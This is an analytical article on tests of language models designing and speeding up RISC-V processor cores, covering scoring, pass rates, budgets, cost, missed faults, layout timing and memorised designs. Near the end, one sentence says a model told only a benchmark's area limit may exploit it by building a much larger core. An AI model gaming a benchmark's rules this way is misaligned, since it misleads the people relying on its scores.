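*HWE Bench* avoids the problem by reporting speed itself, with no maximum, so a new record doesn't change older results. It runs each design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure, and measures how fast it executes CoreMark. The benchmark also includes VexRiscv, a well-known open-source core by human engineers, which gives readers a fixed point of comparison that a scale from 0 to 1 lacks. Five of the language models' designs beat it.

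Each core in OpenAI's test has its own reference, so equal scores on PicoRV32 and Ibex can reflect very different improvements. Suppose the best PicoRV32 design is five times as fast as the original, and the best Ibex design twice as fast. A score of 0.6 would then be a 3x speed-up on PicoRV32 but only 1.2x on Ibex. The unmodified cores would score 0.2 and 0.5 respectively, so a higher score on Ibex would not show that a model is better at improving Ibex than at improving PicoRV32.

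OpenAI's reference is the best throughput observed for a core, regardless of the task, which suggests that both tasks use the same one, though neither 凤凰网 nor 雷峰网 confirmed this. If so, a design that completes 280 million instructions a second scores 0.62 in either task when the best design completes 450 million. A higher average score in the specification task than in the other task would then mean higher average throughput, with failed runs counted as zero.

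If each task had its own reference, comparing scores between tasks could be misleading. Suppose the fastest rewritten core completes 300 million instructions a second and the fastest new one 450 million. A rewritten core running at 280 million would score 0.93, but a new core with the same speed would score 0.62.

### Failures and weak designs in the same average

An average score mixes how often a model's designs work with how fast the working ones are:

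average score = share of runs that pass × average score of the passing designs.

To pass, a design must also stay below the area ceiling. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, of which seven score 0.62 and three fail. Its average is 0.7 × 0.62, or about 0.43. Another model produces ten passing designs that all score 0.43. It has the same average as the first model, which fails more often but scores higher when it passes.

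For a company with reliable automatic checks, the model that fails three times in ten is the better choice, because the company can discard the failures and keep a design that is 44% faster than anything the other model produced. A failure wastes only computing time, and if the attempts are independent, three in a row all fail less than 3% of the time. If the checks are weak, some faulty designs may go undetected, and the model whose designs always work is safer.

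The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. An average score can double because twice as many designs pass or because the working designs are twice as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the PicoRV32 rewrite task could come from either or both. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to report both the share of runs that passed and the average score of the passing designs.

The average score sets a lower limit on the pass rate, because no design can score above 1. If a quarter of the runs fail, the average can't exceed 0.75. 凤凰网 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged about 0.75 when it designed Ibex from a specification, so roughly three quarters or more of those runs must have produced a core that passed the checks and stayed below the ceiling.

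## How the five models compared

Using about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score in the rewrite task on both cores, and its average on PicoRV32 was about twice GPT-6 Astra's. In the specification task, it averaged above 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex. 凤凰网 gave numerical scores for only these two of the 20 combinations of model, core and task, but the comparisons it reported narrow down some of the others.

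| Model | PicoRV32, rewrite | PicoRV32, specification | Ibex, rewrite | Ibex, specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Highest of the five | Above 0.7 | Highest of the five | About 0.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About half of GPT-6.2 Astra's | Above its rewrite score | Below GPT-6.2 Astra's | Above its rewrite score |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 | Below GPT-6.2 Astra's | Above their rewrite scores | Below GPT-6.2 Astra's | Above their rewrite scores |

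GPT-6.2 Astra also scored lower at rewriting each core than at designing it from scratch. If "above 0.7" means between 0.7 and 0.8, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 0.8 at rewriting PicoRV32, and GPT-6 Astra scored below about 0.4. The other three models could have had any score below GPT-6.2 Astra's, so GPT-6 Astra may not have come second.

凤凰网 named a winner only for the rewrite task, so another model may have matched or beaten GPT-6.2 Astra at designing from a specification. 凤凰网 reported that all five models scored higher on the specification task for both cores, while 雷峰网 wrote only that the models generally did better on it.

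The size of GPT-6.2 Astra's lead on Ibex is unknown, but it is probably smaller than on PicoRV32. The unmodified Ibex is already fairly fast, so it may score fairly high. If it scores 0.5, for example, every working design faster than the original scores between 0.5 and 1. One model could then score twice as high as another only if the other's designs often failed.

### Twice the score after eleven weeks

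GPT-6.2 Astra appeared 75 days after GPT-6 Astra in the same product line, so these two models give the cleanest comparison between versions in the test. Sol and Astra also differ in size. Willison (2026) quoted a remark that Sol is smaller than Astra, and that larger models generally perform better and recall obscure facts better.

More recent knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference between the two Astra models. 数字生命卡兹克 (2026), in *深度实测GPT-6.2 Astra，OpenAI在偏科的道路上越走越远了*, gives knowledge cutoffs of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and 18 May for GPT-6.2 Astra. The code of both cores had been public for years by then, so 18 more days of text would add little. A change in how OpenAI trained the model is a more likely explanation. The 75 days don't show how long that change took, because some users had already encountered a GPT-6.2 model in limited trials around 1 November.

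Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference, unless OpenAI made very few runs at this budget. If the two averages were 0.30 and 0.60, the difference would be more than four times its standard error with 99 runs per model, but might be only about twice its standard error with 25 runs per model.

How much the doubling helps a user depends on whether fewer designs failed, the working designs were faster, or both. The invented figures below all give averages of 0.30 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.60 for GPT-6.2 Astra. In each case, 80% of GPT-6.2 Astra's designs pass the checks, and those that pass score 0.75.

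| What improved | GPT-6 Astra: designs that pass | GPT-6 Astra: score of those that pass | GPT-6 Astra: best of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer failures | 40% | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Faster designs | 80% | 0.375 | 0.37 |
| Both equally | 57% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The last column shows what a company could expect if it ran GPT-6 Astra four times and kept the best result, assuming for simplicity that all of a model's working designs are equally fast. On the same basis, GPT-6.2 Astra would reach 0.75. If the two models differed only in failure rate, the newer one would lead by just 15% after four runs, because the older one usually produces at least one good design. If they differed only in speed, the newer one would still be twice as good after any number of runs.

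The reported results fit all three rows. If fewer failures were the only cause, as in the first row, GPT-6 Astra must have failed in at least half of its runs, because GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate would be twice as high and can't exceed 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra's specification score above 0.7 means that more than 70% of its new PicoRV32 designs passed, so it can write a working core fairly reliably. The same figure for GPT-6 Astra is missing, as are the pass rates for rewriting, so for now the results show only that the average doubled.

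Doubling the score can also mean more than doubling the improvement. Suppose the best PicoRV32 design is five times as fast as the original, so the original scores 0.2. If all designs passed, an average of 0.30 would mean that GPT-6 Astra made the core 1.5 times as fast, and an average of 0.60 would mean that GPT-6.2 Astra made it three times as fast. The speed gain would be 50% for the older model and 200% for the newer one, four times as much.

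Scores can't keep doubling for long, because no score can exceed 1. If GPT-6.2 Astra averages more than 0.5, a later model can't double that average. A later model could still find a design faster than the current reference, but that would lower the scores of all the older designs.

The result also does not imply an equal jump in other kinds of work. 数字生命卡兹克 tested GPT-6.2 Astra at launch and found that it reviewed code well but had weaknesses in communication, planning and visual taste. The chip test measures whether the code works and how fast it runs, but not whether an engineer could follow the model's explanation of it.

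GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol would allow a second comparison between versions, but neither outlet reported their scores. The output price halved from the first to the second, so even an unchanged score at the same budget would have meant designs of the same quality for half the money.

### What larger budgets could change

OpenAI ran the test at several token budgets, but 凤凰网 and 雷峰网 reported results only for the budget of about 112,000 tokens. A model that runs out of tokens before its design works gets zero, so without scores at larger budgets, the doubling could mean that GPT-6 Astra is worse at designing processors or just that it needs more tokens.

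Two invented sets of scores for the PicoRV32 rewrite task show the difference. In both, GPT-6.2 Astra scores twice as high as GPT-6 Astra at 112,000 tokens.

| Tokens per run | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, if it is slower | GPT-6 Astra, if it has reached its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56,000 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 112,000 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 224,000 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 448,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.34 |

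In the first case, the older model needs roughly twice as many tokens to get the same result, and its disadvantage almost disappears at the largest budget. In the second, extra tokens barely improve the model's designs. A company could make up for the first kind of weakness by spending more, but not for the second.

Other tests suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra does need fewer tokens. 雷峰网's *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that it uses 22% fewer. If the same reduction applied to RTL and nothing else had changed, GPT-6.2 Astra would do as well with 112,000 tokens as GPT-6 Astra with about 144,000. OpenAI could check this by running the older model with 144,000 tokens. If its score rose from 0.30 to nearly 0.60, shorter reasoning would explain most of the doubling. If it rose to only 0.35, the newer model must also be choosing better designs or making fewer mistakes.

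A fair test of a larger budget would also compare one long run with several short ones. Suppose 40% of a model's designs pass at 112,000 tokens and score 0.75, for an average of 0.30. Two independent runs use 224,000 tokens, and at least one passes 64% of the time, so keeping the better result averages 0.48. A single run of 224,000 tokens is better only if it averages more than that. It could if the model uses the extra tokens to find out why its first design failed, whereas a second independent run may repeat the mistake.

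### Cost per design

GPT-6.2 Astra compares even better on cost. A run of 112,000 output tokens costs $5.60 with GPT-6 Astra and $4.48 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If the doubling came entirely from fewer failures, with pass rates of 40% and 80%, a working design would cost an average of $14.00 with the older model and $5.60 with the newer one. If it came entirely from faster designs, a working design would cost only 20% less but run twice as fast.

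These amounts leave out a cost that grows when a model uses tools. Each time a tool such as a simulator returns a result, the model has to process the earlier text again. OpenAI charges less for this repeated text, which it keeps in a cache (temporary storage). 数字生命卡兹克 reported that the price fell from $1 per million tokens with GPT-6 Astra to $0.40 with GPT-6.2 Astra. If a model loads a processor file of 30,000 tokens and then calls tools 40 times, it rereads 1.2 million cached tokens, which adds $1.20 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.48 with GPT-6.2 Astra. This rereading would use up the budget of 112,000 tokens almost at once, so if the models had tools, OpenAI probably didn't count it.

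In the general comparison of the two models, 雷峰网 reported that the cost of a task fell by almost half. Using 22% fewer tokens at a 20% lower price would cut the cost by only 38%. Cheaper cached text may also explain the larger saving. If cached text made up a third of the old bill, its steeper price cut would bring the total saving to 48%.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, cost about as much as GPT-5.6 Sol on programming tasks when both models worked at their highest effort setting. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, found that GPT-6 Astra used about a third as many tokens, but each token cost 2.5 times as much. It also scored two points higher on the firm's index of programming ability.

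An equal token budget therefore favors GPT-6 Astra more than an equal dollar budget would. Astra's 112,000 output tokens cost $5.60, which would buy 280,000 tokens from GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol needs three times as many tokens for the same work, its 280,000 would do the work of about 93,000 of Astra's, or 83% as much as Astra does for the same money. With the same number of tokens, Sol would do only a third as much. These ratios may not apply to processor design, since Artificial Analysis measured them on ordinary software.

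OpenAI usually presents its models' performance relative to cost. Its launch charts for GPT-6.2, as 数字生命卡兹克 observed, plot performance against the price of a task. A similar chart for the chip test would show whether several cheap runs of GPT-6.1 Sol can compete with one run of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why new designs scored higher

Five models and two cores give ten comparisons between the tasks, and 凤凰网 reports that the specification task had the higher score in all ten. If the tasks were equally hard and each comparison were a coin toss, that would happen about once in a thousand times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they share the same two cores and rules, but the gap is too regular to be an accident, so something about the tasks must cause it.

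雷峰网 pointed to the freedom to plan a new pipeline without the constraints of old code. But a model in the rewrite task could, in principle, have the same freedom as one in the specification task. It could read the old file to learn what the core must do, delete it, and write a new core with the same connections. If the rules allowed this, the old code didn't limit the final design, and the lower scores in the rewrite task would mean that the models kept too much of it. An engineer can make the same mistake by improving a slow circuit step by step when replacing it would be better.

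Such caution is sensible because a model that makes small changes can keep a working version and undo whatever fails. A complete replacement works only when almost all of it is finished, and a model with a limited budget might never get that far. Caution produces fewer failures but also slower cores, so the pass rates would again help explain the scores. If rewritten cores passed more often than new ones but still scored lower on average, the models were probably too careful. If rewritten cores passed less often, the old code was hard to change without breaking it.

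The other explanation is that the new cores could omit performance counters and some additional instructions. PicoRV32, for example, has its own interrupt-handling instructions, which few programs need. A core without such features can score higher by running faster or failing less often.

The gain in speed should be small if the designer is skilled. For example, a designer can split a 64-bit counter of clock cycles into two 32-bit halves and pass the carry to the upper half one cycle later, so that the counter no longer limits the clock speed. But about every 4.3 billion cycles, or 11 seconds at 400 MHz, the upper half is briefly out of date, and a program must not read the counter then.

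An additional instruction can also slow the clock, because the core has to select its result from one more source. If this adds 0.1 nanoseconds to a 2.5-nanosecond critical path, the maximum frequency falls from 400 to 385 MHz, or about 4%. Omitting a few such instructions could explain a small gap between the tasks, but would be unlikely to explain a 40% gap unless the model implemented the extra features poorly.

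Fewer failures could matter more. Suppose the original core has four features that a new design may omit, and a model has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. If the checks cover all four, about 19% of otherwise correct designs would fail. An average of 0.75 without these features would fall to 0.61 with them, even if the working cores were just as fast. Features that the checks never use, such as the split counter, have no such effect. A simulation of a few million cycles would end before the counter's halves disagree.

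The two explanations imply different results on the two cores. If freedom to choose a pipeline is the main cause, the gap should be larger on PicoRV32, whose original structure is further from a fast design. If omitted features are the main cause, the gap should be larger on the core with more features to omit. That is probably Ibex, which supports debugging, memory protection and a larger set of counters, though this depends on the configuration OpenAI used. Because each core has its own reference design, the comparison should use the ratio between the two tasks' scores. This ratio can't be calculated for GPT-6.2 Astra because its rewrite scores are missing.

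Familiarity with the task could contribute to the gap, in addition to the tokens saved by not reading an old file. Designing a simple pipelined RISC-V core is a common exercise in university courses, and many finished examples are public, so a model can follow a pattern that appeared often in its training data. Far fewer people have turned PicoRV32 into a pipelined processor and published the result. A model could therefore score well on the specification task by adapting a known design.

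### An experiment to separate the explanations

The current test appears to change whether the model starts from old code and how many functions the finished core must have at the same time. Adding two kinds of task would separate these factors.

| | All functions of the original required | Some functions optional |
|---|---|---|
| Model starts from existing code | Rewrite task | Additional task |
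| Model starts from written requirements | Additional task | Specification task |

Suppose a model averages 0.50 in the rewrite task and 0.72 in the specification task. OpenAI then adds the missing functions to the specification and the checks, and the model's average for new designs drops to 0.68. The omissions explain only 0.04 of the 0.22 gap, and the remaining 0.18 comes from starting without the old code. If the average had dropped to 0.52, the omissions would explain nearly all of the gap. The other additional task checks this conclusion by letting the model delete counters from the existing core. Its score should rise by about as much as the average for new designs fell when they had to include the counters.

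The rewrite task should also get about 30,000 extra tokens on PicoRV32, to make up for reading the old file. Another variant could give the model the old file and tell it that it may start over. If its score rose to the level of the new designs, the main obstacle would be the model's choice of strategy, which a sentence in the instructions can fix.

OpenAI could get part of the answer without any new runs if it kept the designs. Engineers could add the omitted counters and instructions to a sample of the new cores and estimate their speed again. A drop of 3% would rule out the missing features as the main reason the new cores were faster. Finding out how often the models would have failed if they had had to build those features themselves would still require new runs.

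According to 凤凰网, OpenAI wants stricter functional requirements in future tests. If it tests at least one of the original five models on the same two cores under those requirements, the result will supply the missing comparison in the lower left of the table. If it tests only newer models, a change in the score could come from either the stricter requirements or better models.

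## What a high score leaves unchecked

A core with a high score can still cause problems in a product. It may compute a wrong result in a rare situation, slow down on long programs, or miss its estimated clock speed once the wires are in place. A model may also have reached the score by reproducing a public design from its training data, in which case it could do much worse on a core that was not in that data.

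| Problem | How it would show | Safeguard in the test | Safeguard missing or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | Wrong results in rare situations | Simulation; a design that fails scores zero | Formal proof |
| Slowdown on long programs | IPC drops after millions of cycles | Hidden workloads | Workloads of sufficient length |
| Slower clock after layout | Errors at the estimated frequency | Area ceiling, though a loose one | Place and route |
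| Recalled design | Lower scores on unfamiliar cores | None reported | Unpublished core or instruction set |

### Faults that simulation can miss

OpenAI simulated each design to check whether its output was correct, and used the same checks for both tasks, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、自社AIで半導体の回路設計を改良 AMDの主力GPU設計で最大14％向上* (2026). A simulation runs particular programs with particular memory delays, so it misses any fault that appears only with a different combination.

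In an example pipeline, one stage passes values to the next through a register called `held`. The receiving stage raises the signal `ready_in` when it can take a value. To shorten the critical path, the designer sends this signal back to the sending stage through another register, so the signal to pause reaches that stage one cycle late.

```verilog
always @(posedge clk) begin
    ready_out <= ready_in;
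    if (ready_out)
        held <= data_in;
end
```

While `ready_out` is high, the sender supplies a new value every cycle and `held` stores it. The table shows what happens if the receiving stage pauses in cycle 3.

| Cycle | `data_in` | `ready_out` | `held` | Receiving stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | B | 1 | A | takes A |
| 3 | C | 1 | B | pauses |
| 4 | D | 0 | C | takes C |
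| 5 | D | 1 | C | takes C again |
| 6 | E | 1 | D | takes D |

In cycle 3 the pause hasn't reached the sender yet, so C overwrites B. The receiving stage gets A, C, C, D instead of A, B, C, D. If these values are instructions, the core skips one and executes the next one twice. A test that only counted the values would miss the error, because four still arrive.

A correct version has a spare register that stores C while B waits. A model might remove this register to save area. If the receiving stage accesses memory, it pauses when memory replies late. The harmful pause may never occur in a simulation where memory always replies after the same delay. It could occur constantly in a real device, where the core often shares its memory with other circuits.

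Engineers can vary the memory delay at random, which would expose this fault almost at once. Rarer faults are harder to find this way. Suppose a fault needs three independent events in the same cycle, and each happens in one cycle out of a thousand. The fault then appears about once in a billion cycles. A simulator that runs 100,000 cycles a second takes almost three hours to run that many, while a finished chip at 400 MHz takes 2.5 seconds.

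Formal verification treats the inputs as unknowns instead of trying them one by one. For the pipeline above, engineers would write a property such as "the receiving stage gets every accepted value exactly once and in order". The software turns the circuit and the property into one logical formula and searches for inputs that break the property. It either finds such inputs, which the engineers can replay in a simulator, or proves that none exist. Even a search limited to the first ten cycles after reset would find the lost value, whatever A, B and C are.

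To cover runs of any length, engineers often use induction. They prove that the property holds after reset, and that whenever it holds in one cycle it also holds in the next. The second step can fail on a combination of register values that would cause an error but that the core can never reach from reset. The engineers must then prove that this combination is unreachable. 雷峰网 pointed out that such a proof can also allow a designer to simplify the control logic safely.

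None of the press reports on the RISC-V test mentions formal verification, although OpenAI used Synopsys tools to check that its changes to AMD's circuits preserved their behaviour, and HWE Bench includes formal proofs. Without formal proofs, a high score shows only that a core worked in the situations OpenAI simulated. This is good evidence that the core can run ordinary programs, but a company would need much more evidence before paying to manufacture it.

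Formal verification covers only the properties that engineers write down, so a proof that every instruction gives the right result doesn't rule out a slow core.

### A core that slowed down after 237 repetitions

Itoh and Kadomoto (2026) encountered such a core at the University of Tokyo, as they report in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation*. They used language models to develop a simple RISC-V core into one that can start three instructions per cycle and execute them out of order, so an instruction whose inputs are ready can run before an earlier one that is still waiting. A person set the goals and approved the work. In the setup the paper describes in most detail, GPT models or Claude Opus 5.5 planned and reviewed the changes, and a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, wrote and tested the code.

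The agents could test a design in a simulator or on an FPGA. The records show 29 candidate designs for three changes that made it into the final core. The agents simulated 27 of them, laid out six for the FPGA and ran two on the physical board. They measured speed with CoreMark, which repeats the same set of small tasks. Its rules require a run of at least ten seconds, and 8,000 repetitions took 10.95 seconds on the final core.

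One candidate had a better branch predictor and a small memory for function return addresses. It needed fewer cycles than the previous version in a quick test of ten repetitions, but 9.98% more over 8,000 repetitions on the board. The agent rejected the design after two board runs, and a full simulation confirmed the cycle count more than three hours later.

Simulating the core one repetition at a time showed that the new version used 2.62% fewer cycles than the old one from repetition 2 to 237. At repetition 238 it suddenly slowed down and never recovered, using 10.29% more cycles than the old version from repetition 239 to 2,000.

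The cause was a different predictor, which controls when a load from memory has to wait. An out-of-order core may execute a load before an earlier store has finished. If both use the same address, the load gets an outdated value and the core has to repeat the load. The predictor is meant to prevent this by making such loads wait in future. In this core, a repeated load could leave behind a prediction that made the load wait until the older stores had finished. The core updated the predictor only when a load was repeated, and a load that waited never needed repeating, so the prediction was never corrected. Meanwhile, the waiting load occupied one of the few places for memory instructions. When the agents changed the circuit to erase the prediction instead, the sudden slowdown disappeared in a simulation of 400 repetitions.

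A load that waits too long still gets the right number, so checking the results would not have caught the problem. The slower design would have scored higher on a short speed test. If the old version scored 0.60 in OpenAI's test, the new one would have scored 0.62 on the cycles before the slowdown and 0.55 on the full run.

Itoh and Kadomoto tested their own core, not any design from OpenAI's test, and their single case shows that the problem is real but not how common it is. Some designs in OpenAI's test could contain similar circuits because the area ceiling is so high. The final Tokyo core uses 30,344 lookup tables, the small configurable blocks that make up an FPGA's logic, or 15.7 times the 1,935 listed for a fast version of VexRiscv. An out-of-order core might therefore just fit below a 16-fold ceiling if the original were about as large as VexRiscv, though lookup tables are only a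 rough guide to area on a custom chip. Simpler cores can also have the problem if their speed depends on stored history, as with any branch predictor that learns.

Hidden workloads protect against late slowdowns only if they run long enough. The final Tokyo core needs about 178,000 cycles per repetition, so if the speed was similar when the slowdown began, it began after roughly 40 million cycles. The researchers' simulator ran about 100,000 cycles a second and would have reached that point in about seven minutes. A seven-minute test for each of OpenAI's 9,881 scored runs would take about 1,100 hours of computing, or 11 hours on 100 machines. Smaller cores would take less time. Full CoreMark tests, at almost four hours each, would take about 39,000 hours. The press reports don't give the length of OpenAI's workloads.

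Long runs are much faster on an FPGA than in simulation. The Tokyo group's CoreMark evaluation took 24.5 minutes on the FPGA, including the layout, against 3.91 hours in simulation. HWE Bench uses FPGA software, but its standard procedure lacks the safeguard of running the core on a board. According to Itoh and Kadomoto, it simulates CoreMark and takes only the clock speed from an FPGA layout.

### Clock speed after layout

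A synthesis estimate leaves out the real wires, which are longer in larger cores. A core with 16 times the area has sides four times as long, so a signal crossing it travels four times as far. The delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length, because a longer wire has more resistance and needs more charge to change its voltage. The crossing would therefore take 16 times as long. Amplifying gates along the wire can reduce this to about four times, but they take up area and use power.

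If every design lost 10% of its clock speed, the scores wouldn't change, but some designs lose more than others. In the invented example below, the critical path crosses each core twice.

| | Small core | Large core |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Same as the original | 16 times the original |
| IPC | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Gate delay on the critical path | 2.0 ns | 2.0 ns |
| Estimated frequency | 500 MHz | 500 MHz |
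| Estimated throughput, instructions per second | 410 million | 450 million |
| Wire delay on the same path | 0.1 ns | 0.4 ns |
| Frequency after layout | 476 MHz | 417 MHz |
| Throughput after layout, instructions per second | 390 million | 375 million |

OpenAI's test would put the large core 10% ahead, but after layout it is 4% behind. A good designer would try to avoid the long paths that cause this drop by placing related circuits close together or adding a pipeline stage to give signals time to travel. But a model given only synthesis estimates gets no feedback that would lead it to make these changes.

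The Tokyo agents changed their design in response to timing reports from the FPGA's design software. One improvement let the core skip instructions that only copy a number from one register to another. A cycle lasts 7.684 nanoseconds at the target of 130.137 MHz, and the new circuit took 0.291 nanoseconds too long. It could have run at only about 125 MHz, 3.6% slower than the target. The agents moved some of the data into a separate small memory, and the final core met the target with 0.003 nanoseconds to spare. The delays would be different on a custom chip, because an FPGA's wires and switches are already in place when a designer starts.

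OpenAI accepts that its test is easier than production work. According to 日本時事新聞, the company says three changes would bring the test closer to production work: requiring the features that new designs can currently omit, lowering the limit on area, and checking timing after the software has placed the circuits.

The timing check would do most to correct the ranking in the table, because software can estimate the length of every wire once the gates have positions. A tighter area limit would help indirectly by restricting how far signals travel. With a limit of four times the original area, the sides of a core could be only twice as long, so a signal would have at most about twice as far to go. Requiring all the original features would mainly make the comparison between the two tasks fairer.

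To save computing, OpenAI could lay out a random sample of the 9,881 designs. Laying out only the highest-scoring designs would probably overstate the average loss, because designs with overoptimistic estimates are more likely to score highest.

### Cores that the models may have seen

None of these three changes would show whether a model had worked out a design or remembered it. The code of PicoRV32 and Ibex is public, and so are many faster RISC-V cores. *RVCoreP* (2020), for example, describes a five-stage pipelined core and reports how much each of several optimisations raises its clock speed. It also notes that spreading branch prediction over several stages makes it less accurate. A model that had learned this text would start the test with a good deal of information about how to speed up a small core.

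Public cores also include far more advanced designs. On CoreMark, Itoh and Kadomoto list published results of 2.57 repetitions per second per megahertz for VexRiscv and 5.02 for the out-of-order core NaxRiscv. Their own single-cycle starting point scored 1.36. Adapting an existing design could therefore make a simple core several times as fast. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell which of these cores the models have seen.

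Prior exposure would not make the scored designs any slower. A core that matches VexRiscv in every detail still has to pass the checks and run the hidden workloads. A company that needs a small processor may not care where the idea came from, as long as the licence allows its use, and engineers also learn from published designs.

Exposure to similar designs in training makes a high score weaker evidence that a model would do well on a new problem. A model might design a fast RISC-V core because it was trained on dozens of them, but do badly on a video decoder or a company's private processor. This applies more to the specification task, which has far more public examples.

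Exposure could also affect comparisons between models, since part of an Astra model's lead over a smaller Sol model could come from better recall. This matters less when comparing the two Astra models, though a change in training can also affect how much a model can recall.

OpenAI could easily test for recall by changing how the instructions are encoded, for example by moving the destination register to the front of each instruction and choosing another code for arithmetic. A short script could translate the test programs, and the only part of the core that would have to change is the decoder, which identifies each instruction. The best possible throughput would stay almost the same, so if a model's score fell sharply, it was probably reproducing memorised code.

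A model could still pass this test by recalling a whole pipeline and changing only the decoder. An unpublished instruction set with different rules would make that harder. For example, every subtraction could set a flag that records whether the result was zero, and a later branch could read that flag. Standard RISC-V branches compare two registers directly, so they don't need one. The new core would have to get the latest flag to the branch in time and restore the earlier flag after a wrong branch prediction. Arm processors already use flags, but a model couldn't simply copy a public RISC-V core.

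A lower score on the new instruction set could also mean that it is harder to implement. To check, experienced engineers could design a core for each instruction set under the same rules. If throughput on the new set were 5% lower for the engineers' cores and 40% lower for the model's, difficulty alone would be a poor explanation. For the rewrite task, OpenAI could use a core that a company has never published, ideally one about as slow as PicoRV32. The improvements to AMD's private GPU circuits suggest that the models can do more than recall public code, but those circuits and the scoring were too different for a direct comparison.

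OpenAI built an internal computer security test called ExploitBench because models might have seen the known software flaws in older tests during training. A private processor core would address the same problem in the processor test, but only while it stayed private. OpenAI could publish each core after using it and write a new one for the next edition, which would let others check the old results.

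### What outsiders can check

The reports by 日本時事新聞, 雷峰网 and Ifeng (凤凰网) mention no release of the prompts, test code, finished processor designs or error bars for the scores. By contrast, the Tokyo group posted representative versions of its RTL and selected conversations between its agents online.

The finished designs would be the most useful thing for OpenAI to release. A processor design is a set of text files, so anyone with the right software can examine it without access to the model that wrote it. Engineers could run longer programs on the designs, lay them out, formally verify them and compare their code with public cores. Even the ten best designs from each of the 20 combinations of model, task and core, 200 in all, would be enough to look for serious problems, though not to estimate how common they are across all runs.

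With the test code, outsiders could measure how strict the checks are. They could insert a hundred different faults into a working core, including the lost value described above, and count how many the checks detect. If the checks missed 20, some of the high-scoring designs might well be faulty. The prompts also matter, because a model that is given the exact rules can exploit them. For instance, it may build a much larger core if the prompt mentions the limit of 16 times the original area but not that a smaller design would be better.

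Error bars would show which differences between models are larger than chance would explain. 日本時事新聞 reported that GPT-6.1 Sol beat GPT-5.6 Sol on both cores in the rewrite task, but gave no scores. With 99 runs per model, the standard error of the difference between two averages could be as high as 0.07, so a lead of 0.05 on one core could easily be due to chance.

Outsiders can repeat part of the experiment without a release, because both cores and Yosys are public and OpenAI sells access to its models. At 112,000 output tokens each, 100 attempts to rewrite PicoRV32 would cost about $450 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $560 with GPT-6 Astra, plus input and simulation. That many attempts would be enough to check whether the newer model again scores about twice as high, since the ratio between two models doesn't depend on the reference design.

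Anyone reproducing the scores would need the hidden workloads, the cell library, the configuration of each core and the reference throughput. 日本時事新聞 describes that reference as the highest throughput reached under the same conditions, but doesn't specify whether both tasks use the same one.

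## Other tests of AI on processor design

OpenAI's scores compare models with one another but not with engineers. Other tests published in 2026 include a human design, formal proofs or a finished layout. These tests have far fewer runs than OpenAI's 9,881, so they are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it succeeds.

### Formal proofs and a human-designed rival

*HWE Bench* gives every model the same working core and 15 rounds to make it faster, with three attempts per round. AI Beat (2026) described the procedure after an earlier run of the same project. The starting core has a five-stage pipeline but no cache or branch predictor. One agent proposes a change, such as adding a predictor, and another edits the RTL. The new core must pass formal proofs and match a reference model in simulation. If it is also faster on CoreMark, the next round builds on it.

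This is closer to OpenAI's rewrite task than to designing a processor from scratch, which is what the benchmark's makers call it. The main difference from OpenAI's task is that a model gets up to 45 attempts and can build on the changes that worked.

The table shows the results as of May 2026. Speed is in CoreMark repetitions per second, and dividing it by the clock speed in megahertz gives the work done per cycle. Area is in lookup tables. "Extra high", "high" and "medium" are effort settings.

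| Design | Runs | Best speed | Average speed | Clock of best, MHz | Best speed per MHz | Area of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 3 | 525 | 468 | 220 | 2.39 | 5,500 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 2 | 514 | 505 | 203 | 2.53 | 10,100 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 3 | 462 | 430 | 187 | 2.47 | 9,800 |
| GPT-5.5, medium | 3 | 432 | 424 | 201 | 2.15 | 7,800 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 of 3 finished | 396 | 340 | 166 | 2.39 | 9,900 |
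| VexRiscv (human design) | – | 370 | – | 144 | 2.57 | 3,400 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 355 | 339 | 150 | 2.36 | 10,200 |
| Starting core | – | 283 | – | 127 | 2.23 | 9,600 |

GPT-5.5's best core is 86% faster than the starting core and 42% faster than VexRiscv. It does 7% less work per cycle than VexRiscv, so its lead comes entirely from a 53% faster clock. Unlike in OpenAI's test, the clock speed figure comes from place and route, which makes a lead based on clock speed more believable.

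The ranking of the models is much less certain. GPT-5.5 produced the best single design, but it had three runs to GPT-5.4's two, and GPT-5.4 has the higher average. The published average and spread imply that GPT-5.5's three runs reached about 525, 482 and 398. The standard error of its average is about 37, as large as the gap between the two models, so another three runs could easily reverse the order.

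The entry for Kimi K2.6 also seems to contain an error. The average of 339.5 fits one run that reached 396 and another that never improved on the starting core, but two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 57, not the listed 8.3.

The comparison with VexRiscv is fair in some respects. VexRiscv ran on the same FPGA as the models' cores and, like them, starts at most one instruction per cycle. The version used in the benchmark also matched the published speed per megahertz of VexRiscv's fastest configuration.

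But VexRiscv's designers wrote a core for general use on many FPGAs, while the models could tune theirs to one FPGA and one program, and received a CoreMark result after each successful attempt. VexRiscv is also much smaller. It completes 109 CoreMark repetitions per second for every thousand lookup tables, compared with 95 for GPT-5.5's best core and 51 for GPT-5.4's, so a customer who wanted to fill a chip with small cores might still choose it.

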